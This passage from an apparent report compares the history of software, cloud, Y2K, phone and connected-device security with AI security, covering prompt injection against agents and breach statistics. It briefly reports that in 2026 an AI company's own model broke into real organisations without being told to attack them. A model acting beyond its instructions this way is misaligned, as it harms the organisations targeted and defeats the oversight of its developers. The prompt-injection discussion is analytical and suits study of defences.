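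That month Mark Curphey, who ran software security at the brokerage Charles Schwab, announced the Open Web Application Security Project, or OWASP. He recalls in *The Start of OWASP* (2014) that he could find hardly any guidance on the subject, while vendors filled the mailing list he moderated with marketing. He paid $20 for a hosting account and wrote the first guide over a weekend, and volunteers did most of the rest. In his launch message, *Announcement : The Open Web Application Security Project* (2001), he complained that a firm buying a security review might get anything from someone pressing a "scan now" button to a line-by-line reading of its code. OWASP set out to give attacks standard names and write down a standard way of testing for them, though it could not oblige anyone to follow its advice.

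### Gates stops work on Windows

Microsoft's engineers acted before their chairman did. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 Years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), the security engineer Michael Howard recalls that the team behind .NET, a new platform for internet software, paused development in late 2001 to train its staff and hunt for bugs. That December Howard spent two hours explaining security flaws to Bill Gates and gave him a copy of *Writing Secure Code*, a manual he had co-written. Craig Mundie, a senior executive, then persuaded Gates to back a company-wide programme. This fits Kingdon's account of a policy window quite closely, since the worms had created the problem, the engineers had a solution ready, and Mundie brought the two together.

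On 15 January 2002 Gates told all Microsoft staff that "Trustworthy Computing", which covered reliability and privacy as well as security, was now the company's highest priority. The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed his memo in full. Gates wrote that when staff had to choose between adding features and resolving security issues, "we need to choose security". He gave a version of the bottleneck argument, that customers would be unwilling or unable to use the rest of Microsoft's work unless they trusted its software.

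Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, counted the effort as Microsoft's third security initiative in a year, which was grounds for doubt, but thought it more likely to succeed because it came from the company's leadership. Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) responded that trust "has to be earned".

Gates backed the memo with money. In the last week of January, Microsoft trained everyone who contributed to Windows, 8,500 people, in writing secure code. From 1 February they "stopped and focused entirely on security", Steve Lipner, who helped to run the effort, told CODE Magazine. The halt lasted nearly two months and cost at least $100 million, according to *Gates says Microsoft security push cost $100 mln* (Abreu, 2002). That was about a third of one per cent of Microsoft's annual revenue of roughly $28 billion. The delay to its main product is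 better evidence that security was a priority, as was the delay when Anthropic put off training its next model.

Microsoft could not repeat the halt for every product, so it turned the work into a routine called the Security Development Lifecycle. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes the steps. While designing a program, a team lists what attackers might want from it and how they could get it. The team switches off features that few customers need, then runs automated tools over the code and tests the program with malformed input, a method called fuzzing. A separate security team reviews the result before release. Microsoft required this process for any software that handled personal data, connected to a network or went to businesses, but not for products such as stand-alone games for very young children.

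The routine took years to establish. According to Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*, Lipner's group got its leaders' authorisation about two years after the memo. In November 2005, nearly four years after the memo, Microsoft launched the first products that had gone through the complete process (Microsoft, 2005).

### What Microsoft got for its money

The early results were good. Microsoft publishes a security bulletin when it fixes flaws in a product already on sale. In the first 320 days after release, it issued 40 serious bulletins for Windows 2000 Server but only 9 for its successor, Windows Server 2003. eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* gives a different count of 62 against 24, a fall of 61 per cent rather than 78. The new version of IIS, the software that Gartner had told victims to consider abandoning, needed only one bulletin in two years, for a component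 Microsoft had left out of the standard installation.

These are Microsoft's own figures, and one bulletin can fix several flaws. Lipner and Howard themselves thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions. Part of the improvement came from switching features off, which protects customers without removing any flaws.

Safer new products did not protect computers that still ran the old ones. In January 2003 the Slammer worm infected most of the vulnerable machines on the internet within ten minutes, using a flaw that Microsoft had patched six months before. That August another worm, Blaster, spread through versions of Windows that predated the halt. *Testimony of Richard D. Pethia* cites press estimates of at least $525 million in damage from Blaster.

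Flaws also kept appearing in new versions. After Windows Vista came out, *What security push?*, a post from Purdue University's security centre, CERIAS, asked what the $100 million had achieved. It also repeated one employee's unconfirmed remark that responding to a major flaw often cost Microsoft close to $1 million. If so, 31 fewer serious bulletins would have saved about $31 million in less than a year on one product. The halt may therefore have been a reasonable investment even without counting the benefit to customers.

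The most durable change was probably in compilers, the programs that turn a programmer's code into something a computer can run. Microsoft's compiler gained an option to place a check value in memory beside the slots that attackers tried to overflow. If a long input overwrites the value, the program stops before the attacker can take it over. Lee Holmes, a Microsoft security architect, notes in the company's anniversary article that ordinary developers could block whole classes of attack by setting a few such options, without having to understand the attacks. James Forshaw, an outside researcher, writes in the same article that exploitable bugs are harder to find than they were 20 years earlier, "and yet there are more places to look".

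### Making companies answer for breaches

In April 2002 a hacker broke into the computers of California's payroll department, which held the names, salaries and Social Security numbers of more than 260,000 state employees. InformationWeek reported that the employees did not find out for two months. The victims included state legislators, according to the law firm Littler. Five months after the break-in, the governor approved the California Legislature's *SB 1386* (2002), which took effect on 1 July 2003.

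The law required any organisation doing business in California to inform residents if an intruder had acquired their unencrypted personal information, but it did not prescribe any security measures. Companies could no longer keep such thefts quiet, which Brundage fears AI companies might do. The duty did not apply to encrypted data, which gave companies a reason to buy encryption tools.

Schneier (2007), in *Security-Breach Notification Laws*, quotes a study in which security chiefs said that the duty to notify people of breaches had "empowered them" to introduce encryption, auditing and new access controls. They also said that news of breaches elsewhere helped keep colleagues alert. Their departments gained from the law, so they may be biased, but they were at least reporting what firms bought and did.

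The benefit to the public is less certain. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2021) attributes no more than 30 per cent of known identity thefts to corporate breaches, so even a law that prevented every such breach would not have prevented most of the thefts.

Card companies set security rules through contracts instead of legislation. In December 2004 Visa, Mastercard and others combined their separate rules into the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which shops had to follow to accept cards. If a shop didn't comply and lost card numbers, the card companies could fine its bank, which would usually pass the fine on to the shop. The standard required firms to develop web software according to secure coding guidelines such as OWASP's, which volunteers had started over a weekend.

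This did not prevent the biggest thefts. In January 2009 Heartland Payment Systems, which processed card payments for other businesses, disclosed that intruders had been in its network. Prosecutors later said the gang had used SQL injection and taken more than 130 million card numbers from Heartland and several other companies. An assessor had certified Heartland as compliant with the card standard, but an annual assessment was a poor way to find one flawed web form. The standard had made it clear who would pay for a failure, and the breach cost Heartland about $140 million, more than the minimum Gates gave for halting work on Windows.

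### Ten years from flaw to loss

The table compares SQL injection with buffer overflows, which the Morris worm had already exploited in 1988.

| Stage | Buffer overflows | SQL injection |
|---|---|---|
| Public demonstration | November 1988 | December 1998 |
| Large losses | July 2001 (Code Red), after nearly 13 years | 2008 and 2009, after about 10 years |
| Attention from people with power over developers | January 2002 (Gates memo), six months after Code Red | December 2004 (card standard), before the largest losses |
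| Safer products | April 2003 to November 2005, 15 to 46 months after the memo | Gradual, as developers adopted new frameworks |

Large losses from SQL injection began when attackers automated it. Until then, an attacker had generally worked on one site at a time. The Pwnie Awards, annual prizes in the security community, noted reports that automated SQL injection attacks had compromised more than half a million websites in one year, apparently 2008.

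OWASP's ranking of the main risks to web applications roughly follows the damage they cause. SecurityWeek reports that injection attacks rose from sixth on the first list, in 2003, to first in 2013. Part of that rise came from changes in the categories, since the top item in 2003 overlapped with injection. OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) ranks injection fifth, down from third in 2021. Injection still accounts for more publicly recorded vulnerabilities than any other category, but it is also among the most tested, and it includes many attacks that do not involve databases. OWASP now describes SQL injection as low in frequency and high in impact.

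The decline came more from better defaults than from better-informed programmers. Most developers now build on frameworks, which provide ready-made code for common tasks such as storing data and usually separate commands from values automatically. NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026) says that a developer almost has to make an extra effort to introduce SQL injection. Forristal's advice was correct from the start, but it took about 25 years to reach this point.

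By contrast, only six months separated Code Red from the Gates memo. Executives can respond quickly once customers are publicly harmed and threatening to leave. The long delays came before that, when the flaw was known but ignoring it had few consequences, and afterward, while safer products slowly replaced the old ones.

### Whether security ever led the agenda

Security was Microsoft's top priority for a time, and for two months in early 2002 it displaced all other work on the company's most important product. But Gates opened his memo by remarking that he sent one about the highest priority "every few years". Earlier memos had covered the internet and .NET, and in October 2005 he sent staff another, about internet services. On a generous count, security was the top priority for less than four years, and even then part of the reason for prioritising it was to make .NET a success.

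Microsoft kept spending on security after Gates had moved on. By 2022 it employed more than 8,500 security experts, about as many people as it had trained for the halt. Attention fell from its peak but the institutions survived, as Downs would have predicted.

Outside Microsoft, security does not appear to have led the agenda. Microsoft's *When It Comes to Protection from Vulnerabilities, Process Trumps "Many Eyes"*, an article from about 2007, cites an estimate by the research firm Forrester that security took 10 per cent of IT budgets on average. That is a substantial share, but website security was only part of it. Members of Congress introduced numerous bills for a national breach notification law from 2005 onwards, and Regan (2009) was still discussing their chances of passing.

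The equivalent of the middle reading is defensible for the web in the years after 2001. The broad reading was briefly true of one company, which was unusually exposed because its software ran on most of the world's personal computers and its customers had just received professional advice to consider leaving.

### McGraw's comparison with the early 1990s

Gary McGraw, who co-wrote one of the first books on software security, has drawn the comparison with AI for years. In The Parallax's 2019 interview *Freshly (un)retired, Gary McGraw takes on machine-learning security*, he said people were building machine-learning systems without really thinking about security, which reminded him of software in the early 1990s. The interviewer reported his view that securing these systems would be one of the defining cybersecurity struggles of the next decade. This forecast fits the narrow reading and has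 about three years left.

The comparison of incentives holds up well. A company that releases an AI product early gets the sales, while its customers and their customers bear much of the cost of a breach. Martens (2026), in *We've Been Here Before and We Knew It Was Coming*, observes that no executive gets a bonus for a breach that never happened. Martens is less persuasive in crediting the end of the old pattern to a shift towards monitoring systems as they run. Martens writes for Upwind, a company that sells security software, and on the record above, compilers, frameworks and features switched off by default deserve at least as much credit.

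AI companies take the problem more seriously than Microsoft did in 1998. They publish their failure rates for prompt injection, whereas Microsoft told the people who reported SQL injection not to worry. In that respect AI in 2026 looks more like software in 2002 than in the early 1990s. This time security specialists are also focusing on the problem before it has done much damage. OWASP ranks prompt injection first on its separate list for language models even though few incidents have been recorded, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

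The methods of software security carry over to AI less well than the incentives do. *Building Security into Software* (McGraw, 2020) ranks seven practices by effectiveness and puts code review first, because nearly every project has code that a tool can check. Nobody can review a model's weights that way, so AI developers rely heavily on penetration testing, in which friendly attackers try to break the system. McGraw ranks this third and warns against using it alone. Lipner and Howard also concluded that it was not the way to achieve security, because finding many flaws at that stage mainly means that the earlier steps failed.

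McGraw applied this to language models in *Interview with Gary McGraw* (McGraw and Farrow, 2024), saying "You cannot pen test your way to security". His institute had listed 81 risks in such models, 23 of them inside a "black box" that only the developer can open. He wanted regulators to make developers disclose what had gone into each model, like the ingredients on a can of food, though he admitted that this would not explain how the model works. Controlled experiments are also difficult, because a programmer can change one line of code and compare the two versions, but training two large models to compare them could cost more than $100 million.

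The web's engineers had a clean fix but took decades to apply it everywhere. AI's engineers are still looking for one, though if they find it, they may be able to deliver it much faster. Code Red spread through servers whose owners had not installed a patch, but a company that runs a model on its own computers can replace it for every customer overnight. Attacks on recent models succeed less often, which suggests that fast replacement already helps. It does not help with models that people have downloaded, or with the permissions that each firm gives its own agents. Those resemble the old servers, which stayed vulnerable until somebody at each company installed the patch.

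Companies are also adopting AI agents faster than they adopted database-backed websites. When SQL injection became public, few websites had a substantial database, so the number of targets grew over a decade. Companies gave agents access to email and code within four years of ChatGPT's release, often without adequate defences.

Willison named prompt injection in September 2022. If it followed SQL injection's timetable, large losses would begin in about 2032, and it would still be near the top of the rankings in 2036. Fast adoption could bring the losses sooner. The problem could also decline more slowly because it has no clean fix, unless developers can keep cutting the success rate of attacks or firms keep their agents' permissions tight.

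## What happened with the cloud, the Year 2000 problem and mobile phones

Cloud computing, which means renting computers, storage or software in somebody else's data centre, raised many of the worries that companies now have about AI agents. Amazon began renting out storage and servers in 2006, and companies that used them put their customers' records on machines they did not own and could not inspect. Executives said in repeated surveys that this worried them, but most of them still used the cloud.

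### A worry that did not stop the cloud

In 2008 the research company IDC asked 244 technology executives and their business colleagues about the cloud. Security was "by far, the number one concern", according to IDC's *IT Cloud Services User Survey, pt.2* (2008). A year later IDC surveyed 263 people, and CRN's *IDC* reports that security, availability and performance were again the three biggest worries. In a 2009 Forrester survey of more than 2,200 technology decision-makers in North America and Europe, about half gave security and privacy as their top reason for not using the cloud.

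These answers were a poor guide to what firms would do. In the month it published the 2008 results, IDC (2008) forecast that cloud spending would almost triple to $42 billion by 2012 despite these worries. By 2025, the world was spending about $720 billion a year on public cloud services, on Gartner's broader definition.

The design of the 2008 survey helps explain the gap. Respondents rated each benefit and each challenge separately, so nobody had to choose between security and something else they wanted. They rated speed highest among the benefits. A sales manager could sign up for an online customer database instead of waiting for the IT department to build one.

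As late as 2019, Gartner's *Is the Cloud Secure?* (Panetta, 2019) reported that security concerns had led some chief information officers to limit their use of the cloud. Adoption might have been faster without these concerns. But for most firms security was a reason to hesitate and ask for assurances, a much weaker bottleneck than the one people now argue it is for AI agents.

### Who has to protect what

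Cloud companies offered those assurances partly by dividing security work with their customers. Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, Amazon is responsible for security "of" the cloud, which covers the buildings, the hardware and the software that lets many customers share a machine. The customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud, including its data and the settings that control who can reach it.

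How security work is divided between Amazon and the customer depends on the service. A customer that rents a bare virtual server has to patch the operating system, maintain its own programs and configure the firewall. If it rents only storage, Amazon takes care of the operating system, but the customer must still decide which files to encrypt and who may open them. The customer has to decide who gets access whatever the service, because Amazon cannot know which of a bank's employees should see its loan applications.

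Besides dividing duties with a cloud provider, each US government agency had to satisfy itself that the provider was doing its part. In December 2011, *Security Authorization of Information Systems in Cloud Computing Environments*, by the government's chief information officer (VanRoekel, 2011), created a common approval scheme called FedRAMP. A provider would hire an accredited outside assessor to test its service against a standard list of requirements. A board from the departments of defence and homeland security and the government's purchasing agency could then grant a provisional approval, which any other agency could reuse. Agencies had to write the requirements into their contracts, and services already in use had two years to comply.

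The memo presented FedRAMP mainly as a way to adopt the cloud faster and more cheaply, but the approvals became a bottleneck. FedRAMP (2025) later described a backlog of nearly 90 services when it planned to complete only 50 approvals that year, and new applicants without an agency sponsor could expect to wait two to three years. Security requirements therefore delayed cloud adoption in the one large organisation that made formal approval compulsory, though much of the delay came from a shortage of reviewers and sponsors rather than from any danger in the services.

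*Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* (Young, 2024) replaced the program's original policy in July 2024, and a faster route to certification followed. By November 2026, FedRAMP listed 557 certified services, 37 of them through that route. Recent additions included the AI coding tool Cursor and the AI search company Perplexity. Both went through a scheme that officials had designed for the cloud, as one would expect from the absorption argument.

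### From distrusting the provider to distrusting the settings

During the 2010s the main worry shifted from cloud providers to their customers. Large providers turned out to be fairly good at protecting their own machines, while customers kept leaving data open by mistake. Panetta advises executives to ask "Am I using the cloud securely?" instead of "Is the cloud secure?" and predicts that 99 per cent of cloud security failures through 2025 will be the customer's fault.

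A 2019 data theft from the American bank Capital One exploited such a fault. The thief, Paige Thompson, had worked for Amazon's cloud business. She built a tool that searched for misconfigured Amazon accounts, according to Fortune's *Ex-Amazon cloud worker convicted of massive Capital One hack* (2022). At Capital One it found a badly configured firewall on a server the bank rented. Thompson sent the firewall a request, which it passed on to an internal address that only the bank's own software should have been able to reach. That address issues temporary passwords to programs running on the server. Thompson received one for an account that could list and read the bank's stored files, and she copied them.

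The firewall had a confused deputy flaw, the same kind that David C sees in language models. The theft would have been much smaller if the firewall's account had had access to fewer files, and limiting a mail assistant's access would have the same effect.

Prosecutors said Thompson broke into the accounts of more than 30 Amazon customers and took personal information on more than 100 million people. The American bank regulator, the OCC (2020), fined Capital One $80 million for failing to assess the risks properly before it moved to the cloud. Amazon paid no such fine, because its systems had worked as designed. But a few months after the theft became public, Amazon introduced a version of the password service that is much harder to trick, though customers could keep using the old one.

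That change points to a weakness in the 99 per cent figure, because whether a failure is the customer's fault depends on how the provider has divided responsibility. Security Boulevard's *Is Your Fate In the Cloud?* (2021) accepts the prediction as roughly true but treats it as a sign that something needs fixing. It asks whether the cloud's builders or its users have more money and knowledge to deal with the difficult parts.

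Thefts from customers of Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses data for other businesses, raised the same question in 2024. The investigators, Mandiant, found that the attackers had logged in with passwords collected by malware on other computers, some as early as November 2020, and had not broken into Snowflake itself, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The passwords worked where customers had not changed them, had not turned on multifactor authentication (which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone), and had not limited logins to trusted locations. Snowflake and Mandiant sent warnings to about 165 customers, less than 2 per cent of the total, including the telephone company AT&T and the ticket seller Ticketmaster.

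Under the shared responsibility model, the customer was responsible for every one of these failures. But Snowflake had let customers protect huge collections of data with a password alone, and it could change that for all of them. Doing so took more than two years. A sudden ban would have broken customers' automated programs that logged in with passwords. Snowflake first planned to block password-only logins by November 2025. Its later timetable, in *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins*, scheduled the move to strong authentication for all users for August to October 2026.

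AI companies could face the same choice over their agents. A developer can require human approval before an agent sends money or private files to a new address, or let customers turn that requirement off. If customers can turn it off, many probably will, and the resulting thefts will count as their fault.

### What cloud security is worth now

In March 2025 Google agreed to pay $32 billion for Wiz, a five-year-old company that finds dangerous settings and other weaknesses in its customers' cloud accounts (Google, 2025). The deal closed a year later, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Google Completes $32 Billion Acquisition of Wiz* (2026). The price was about 46 times what F5 agreed to pay for the agent security company Zenity, and nearly twice what all the world's customers were expected to spend on cloud security products in 2026. Google was therefore betting heavily on growth, or on security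 helping it to win cloud customers from Amazon and Microsoft.

That annual figure, $17.1 billion, comes from a Gartner forecast summarised in Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner’s $246.2B Security Forecast shows 10 categories growing 2x to 3x* (2026), and was about 7 per cent of all spending on information security. Cloud security was the seventh largest of Gartner's eleven market segments but the fastest growing, and the forecast puts it fourth by 2030, with 11 per cent of the market. Software Strategies Blog's *Security vendors are outgrowing Gartner’s 12.7% forecast* gives a later forecast of $20.8 billion for 2027, more than four times what Gartner expects firms to spend on securing AI that year.

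Firms spent about $13 billion on cloud security products in 2025, less than 2 per cent of what they spent on public cloud services.

These figures leave out much of the security spending related to the cloud. When a company buys software to manage its employees' logins, Gartner counts the purchase under identity, even if every login is to a cloud service. Gartner (2025) said in July 2025 that spending on security software was growing faster than other security spending because of the continuing move to the cloud. The cloud's real share of security work is therefore far above 7 per cent, but it can't be calculated from budgets.

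In the same forecasts, Gartner expects spending on network access control, an older speciality that restricts which devices may join an office network, to fall from $981 million to $370 million by 2030. Software Strategies Blog explains that broader platforms are absorbing it. Companies will still check devices, but they will no longer buy a separate product to do it.

### The Year 2000 problem

Security became a bigger concern with both the web and the cloud, so we can learn little from those two cases alone about what makes an issue last. A fair comparison also needs issues that faded or never became as serious as people feared. The Year 2000 problem faded the fastest. It was a fault rather than an attack, but it is the clearest example of one computer problem taking over technology departments everywhere.

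Programmers had long saved memory by storing only the last two digits of the year. In 1999 a program could work out the age of someone born in 1960 by subtracting 60 from 99, which gives 39. In 2000 the same program would subtract 60 from 0 and get minus 60. It might then stop, reject the record or miscalculate a pension without warning.

The repair was simple but laborious. Engineers had to find every date in millions of lines of code, often written by people who had since retired. They could store years with four digits and convert all the old data to match. A cheaper method was to make the program read 00 to 29, for example, as 2000 to 2029 and everything else as the 1900s. That only postponed the problem, and a few systems failed in 2020 because their programmers had chosen that year as the limit. With either method, engineers had to test everything together, since a repaired program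 could still receive bad dates from another company's program.

Peter de Jager, a Canadian consultant, brought the Year 2000 problem to wide attention with his 1993 article *Doomsday 2000* in the trade paper Computerworld. By the mid-1990s Gartner estimated that repairs would cost $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide. In November 1999 the US Commerce Department put the American cost at about $100 billion between 1995 and 2001, or roughly $365 per resident. The American total was about 1,000 times the minimum cost Gates gave for halting work on Windows. The federal government's share was more than $8 billion.

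The deadline explains much of this. An executive who puts off a security project will usually get through the year without a disaster, and can put it off again, but Year 2000 repairs had to be finished by 1 January 2000. A firm that neglected the work would also suffer the failure in its own payroll or billing system, and everyone would know whose fault it was. Regulators added pressure by making listed companies tell investors how ready they were. Late in 1999 many large firms stopped making all other changes to their systems. At least for some months, the Year 2000 problem dominated their technology agenda in the way the broad reading predicts for AI security.

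Very little went wrong when the year 2000 began, and people still disagree about whether the repair work was the reason. Those who think much of it was wasted point to countries such as Italy, Russia and South Korea, which did far less and also had few serious failures. Many small firms and schools did almost nothing. The consultants and software sellers who raised the alarm made a lot of money from it. On this view, organisations should have repaired their most important systems and fixed the rest only if they broke.

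Engineers who worked on the Year 2000 problem say they found real faults in testing, including some that would have stopped important systems. Countries that started late could install repairs that American and British companies had already paid for, and many depended less on old custom-written programs. Some faults that slipped through did harm. A computer in Sheffield used the wrong ages for pregnant women and miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 of them. Nobody noticed for months, which shows the danger of waiting until something visibly breaks.

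Both sides are probably right about different parts of the work. Repairing the large systems of banks, insurers and government departments seems to have been necessary, but inspecting every lift and coffee machine with a chip in it mostly was not. The low number of serious failures in January 2000 can't settle the matter, because it could mean either that the repairs worked or that the threat was exaggerated. AI security could be just as hard to judge in 2036 if losses stay low after heavy spending.

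Attention to the Year 2000 problem fell almost to zero within weeks, whereas in Downs's cycle it usually stays above its old level after the peak. Some benefits lasted, including newer systems, lists of what software each company owned, and emergency plans that some New York firms used after the attacks of September 2001. But no permanent profession or budget grew out of the problem, because the work was finished.

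### Phones: the attacks that mostly did not come

In 2004 researchers received a sample of Cabir, the first worm to spread between mobile phones. It copied itself over Bluetooth, a short-range radio link, and did little harm beyond draining the battery. Antivirus companies expected much worse to follow, because billions of phones would soon hold people's messages, location and bank accounts.

Apple and Google prevented most of the harm from malicious phone apps by controlling what phones could run. On a typical personal computer at the time, any program the owner installed could read all the owner's files. When Apple opened its App Store in 2008, developers had to register, submit each app for review and sign it digitally. The iPhone would not run an app without that signature. Each app ran in a sandbox, where it could not read another app's data. If a harmful app got through, Apple could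 remove it from the store and stop it from running. Google was more permissive with Android, which lets owners install apps from outside its store, but it also used sandboxes and later scanned phones for harmful apps.

Google reported that fewer than 1 per cent of Android devices had a potentially harmful app in 2014. Among devices that only installed apps from Google's own store, the figure was below 0.15 per cent. Google was reporting on its own product, and people who install apps from unknown sites may be careless in other ways, but the difference is large and in the expected direction.

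In 2015 researchers announced a group of Android flaws, known as Stagefright, that could let an attacker take over a phone with a single multimedia message. They estimated that 950 million phones were vulnerable, but no mass attack followed. Google started publishing security fixes every month, although many phone makers were slow to pass them on. The most serious attacks on phones have instead been expensive and aimed at a small number of people. Governments have, for example, used Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group, against journalists and dissidents.

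Phone security therefore became important to a few companies but remained a minor matter for nearly everyone else. The drawback was that the platform owners gained a great deal of power, and they also took a commission of up to 30 per cent on sales through their stores. Since 2024 European competition law has forced Apple to allow other app stores in the EU, although Apple objected that this would make phones less safe.

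AI developers have some of the same control over the models they host, but a published model has no platform owner. Reviewing apps works because the danger is in the program, which the reviewer can examine before anyone installs it. Prompt injection, however, arrives in ordinary emails and web pages, which no store could review in advance. Agents are also meant to get around the sandbox. An assistant that reads your mail, checks your calendar and pays your bills is useful because it carries information from one app to another.

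### Cameras that attacked strangers

Makers of connected devices such as cameras and home routers had neither a gatekeeper nor a deadline. In 2013 an anonymous researcher disclosed having taken over about 420,000 devices, mostly by logging in with factory passwords such as "admin", and having used them to map the internet. Despite this clear warning, manufacturers went on selling devices that could be taken over in the same way.

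Three years later a program called Mirai did the same thing for worse purposes. The young men who wrote it mainly wanted to knock rival servers for the game Minecraft offline. Mirai scanned the internet for devices, tried about 60 common factory usernames and passwords, and reported each success to its operators. Each infected device then helped to find more. At its peak Mirai controlled about 600,000 devices, and its operators could order them all to send data to one target until it could no longer respond to anyone else. In October 2016 such an attack on Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites unreachable for hours.

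The owner of an infected camera usually noticed nothing, because the camera still worked, and the manufacturer had already made its sale. Almost all of the damage fell on people who had not bought the camera, so the manufacturer's customers did not threaten to leave the way Microsoft's had after Code Red. Brundage's argument about stolen models applies even more clearly here.

Only governments could change that, and they took years. A Californian law that requires a unique password for each device, or makes the owner set one, took effect in 2020. Britain banned shared default passwords in April 2024. The main duties in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers nearly all products with digital parts, are due to apply in December 2027, eleven years after the attack on Dyn. In 2025 the internet company Cloudflare measured an attack by Aisuru, a newer network of hijacked devices, at almost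 30 terabits per second, nearly 50 times the size of one of Mirai's best-known early attacks.

### The cases compared

The table shows how many years passed from an early public warning, or for the cloud from Amazon's first service, to when attention seems to have peaked. The dates involve some judgement.

| Case | Trigger | Who could impose a fix | Years to peak attention | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
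| Web | Worms of 2001, later mass theft of card numbers | Microsoft, card companies, makers of frameworks | About 13 for buffer overflows, about 12 for SQL injection | Safer defaults, permanent security teams |
| Cloud | Data leaving the company's own machines, then thefts such as Capital One's | Providers for the infrastructure, each customer for its settings | 2 to 3 for fear of the provider; spending is still rising after 20 | A growing product category, official approval schemes |
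| Year 2000 | A fixed date | Each organisation, under pressure from regulators | About 6 | Newer systems and emergency plans, but no lasting budget |
| Phones | Early worms and predictions of worse | Apple and Google | No clear peak | Reviewed apps, sandboxes, costly targeted spyware |
| Connected devices | Mirai | Manufacturers, once governments obliged them | About 3 | Slow regulation, larger attacks |

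Only the Year 2000 problem led the technology agenda across the economy, and it disappeared within months. Web and cloud security lasted, but apart from Microsoft in the early 2000s, it is hard to find a large company that put either above all its other technology work. None of the five issues both led and lasted, though five cases chosen by hand can't establish a rule. A plausible explanation is that an issue lasts when the work on it has no end, but people give top priority to work they can see an end to.

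Web and cloud security remained a concern because attackers adapt and each customer has to repeat the work. Cloud customers change their settings every week and thieves keep looking for the latest mistake, whereas no one was trying to break a Year 2000 date once an engineer had corrected it. AI security also faces attackers who adapt, and it requires repeated work from each customer wherever firms decide for themselves what their agents may do. If AI developers took over most of those decisions, as Apple did for apps, AI security could become a large concern for a few companies and a small one for their customers.

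It also matters whether the people who suffer the losses can do something about them. Microsoft's customers could buy from a competitor, and Capital One answered to a regulator, but the victims of Mirai had no dealings with the camera makers. A firm whose AI agent sends its money to a thief has a strong reason to tighten the agent's permissions. But if a stolen model helps somebody attack hospitals, the hospitals have no contract with the developer and may never learn where the model came from. Without government action, developers could neglect protection against model theft, as the camera makers neglected security.

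AI security has no deadline, fixed or estimated. The closest current equivalent to the Year 2000 problem is the need to replace encryption before quantum computers can break it, which Gartner expects in 2029 or 2030. According to Software Strategies Blog, 51 per cent of organisations have not started, so an estimated date evidently creates less urgency than 1 January 2000 did. AI security also lacks a known fix for prompt injection, so no executive can promise a board that one year of heavy spending will complete the work.

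Judging by these precedents, the strict version of the claim would seem to make AI security most like cloud security, with spending that grows for decades and takes a respectable but not dominant share of security budgets. The precedents are a weaker guide to the loose version. Clouds, phones and cameras gave attackers new targets, and hijacked cameras let them send more traffic, but none of these technologies could find a flaw in a hospital's software and write a program to exploit it.

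## How much damage has been done so far

By the end of 2025, AI had made many attackers faster, but most break-ins still began with an unpatched flaw, a stolen password or a deceived employee. More serious cases followed in 2026. In some of the most alarming, an AI company's own model broke in, though nobody had told it to attack a real organisation.

### How intruders get in

Three annual reports give a broad view of break-ins, though they count different things. Verizon, an American telecoms company, pools records from many contributors. It defines an incident as an event that compromises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information. It also classes an incident as a breach if an unauthorised party is confirmed to have received data, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Mandiant, which belongs to Google, reports on the intrusions its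 staff investigate. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, analyses incidents at European organisations.

The main figures come from Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) and Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishing Dominates EU-Wide Intrusions, says ENISA*.

| Report | Sample | Period | Leading ways in |
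|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | Over 22,000 breaches in 145 countries | November 2024 to October 2025 | Software flaws 31%, stolen credentials 13% |
| Mandiant | Over 500,000 hours of investigations | 2025 | Software flaws 32%, voice phishing 11% |
| ENISA | 4,875 incidents | July 2024 to June 2025 | Phishing 60%, software flaws 21% |

The results for phishing probably differ so much because the samples do. Companies tend to call Mandiant after a serious intrusion, and its percentages cover only cases where it could identify the entry point, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. But the leading methods in all three reports are old. People also still play a large part. Verizon estimates that they contributed to 62 per cent of breaches, for example by falling for a trick, according to eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR*.

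For the first time in the 19 years of Verizon's report, attackers broke in more often through software flaws than with stolen credentials. Verizon links this to attackers who use AI to exploit known flaws within hours instead of months. Mandiant's figures suggest that AI is at most part of the explanation, because software flaws have topped its list of how attackers break in for six years running, and the first of those years ended almost two years before ChatGPT appeared.

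All three samples end before April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the attackers in them had much weaker models than today's. If Verizon keeps to its usual schedule, its first report to cover most of 2026 will appear in the spring of 2027.

### How many breaches involve AI

Verizon's 31 per cent covers every breach that began with a software flaw, including those by attackers who never used AI. Several readers took it for a count of AI-driven attacks. The company's announcement said that nearly a third of breaches start with software flaws "in an AI world". Reuters' *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says* (2026) turned this into a statement about "AI-detected vulnerabilities", and ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026) reported the figure under a headline about AI-assisted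 attacks.

IBM's annual study of breach costs (2026) found that one in four malicious breaches were "AI-enabled", mostly through deepfake impersonation and malware. That share was 56 per cent higher than a year earlier, which implies a rise from about 16 per cent. The study covered 602 organisations that had suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

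AI-enabled breaches cost $6 million on average, about $1 million more than breaches overall. AI did not necessarily cause the difference. Criminals may use deepfakes mainly against large companies, whose breaches would cost more anyway.

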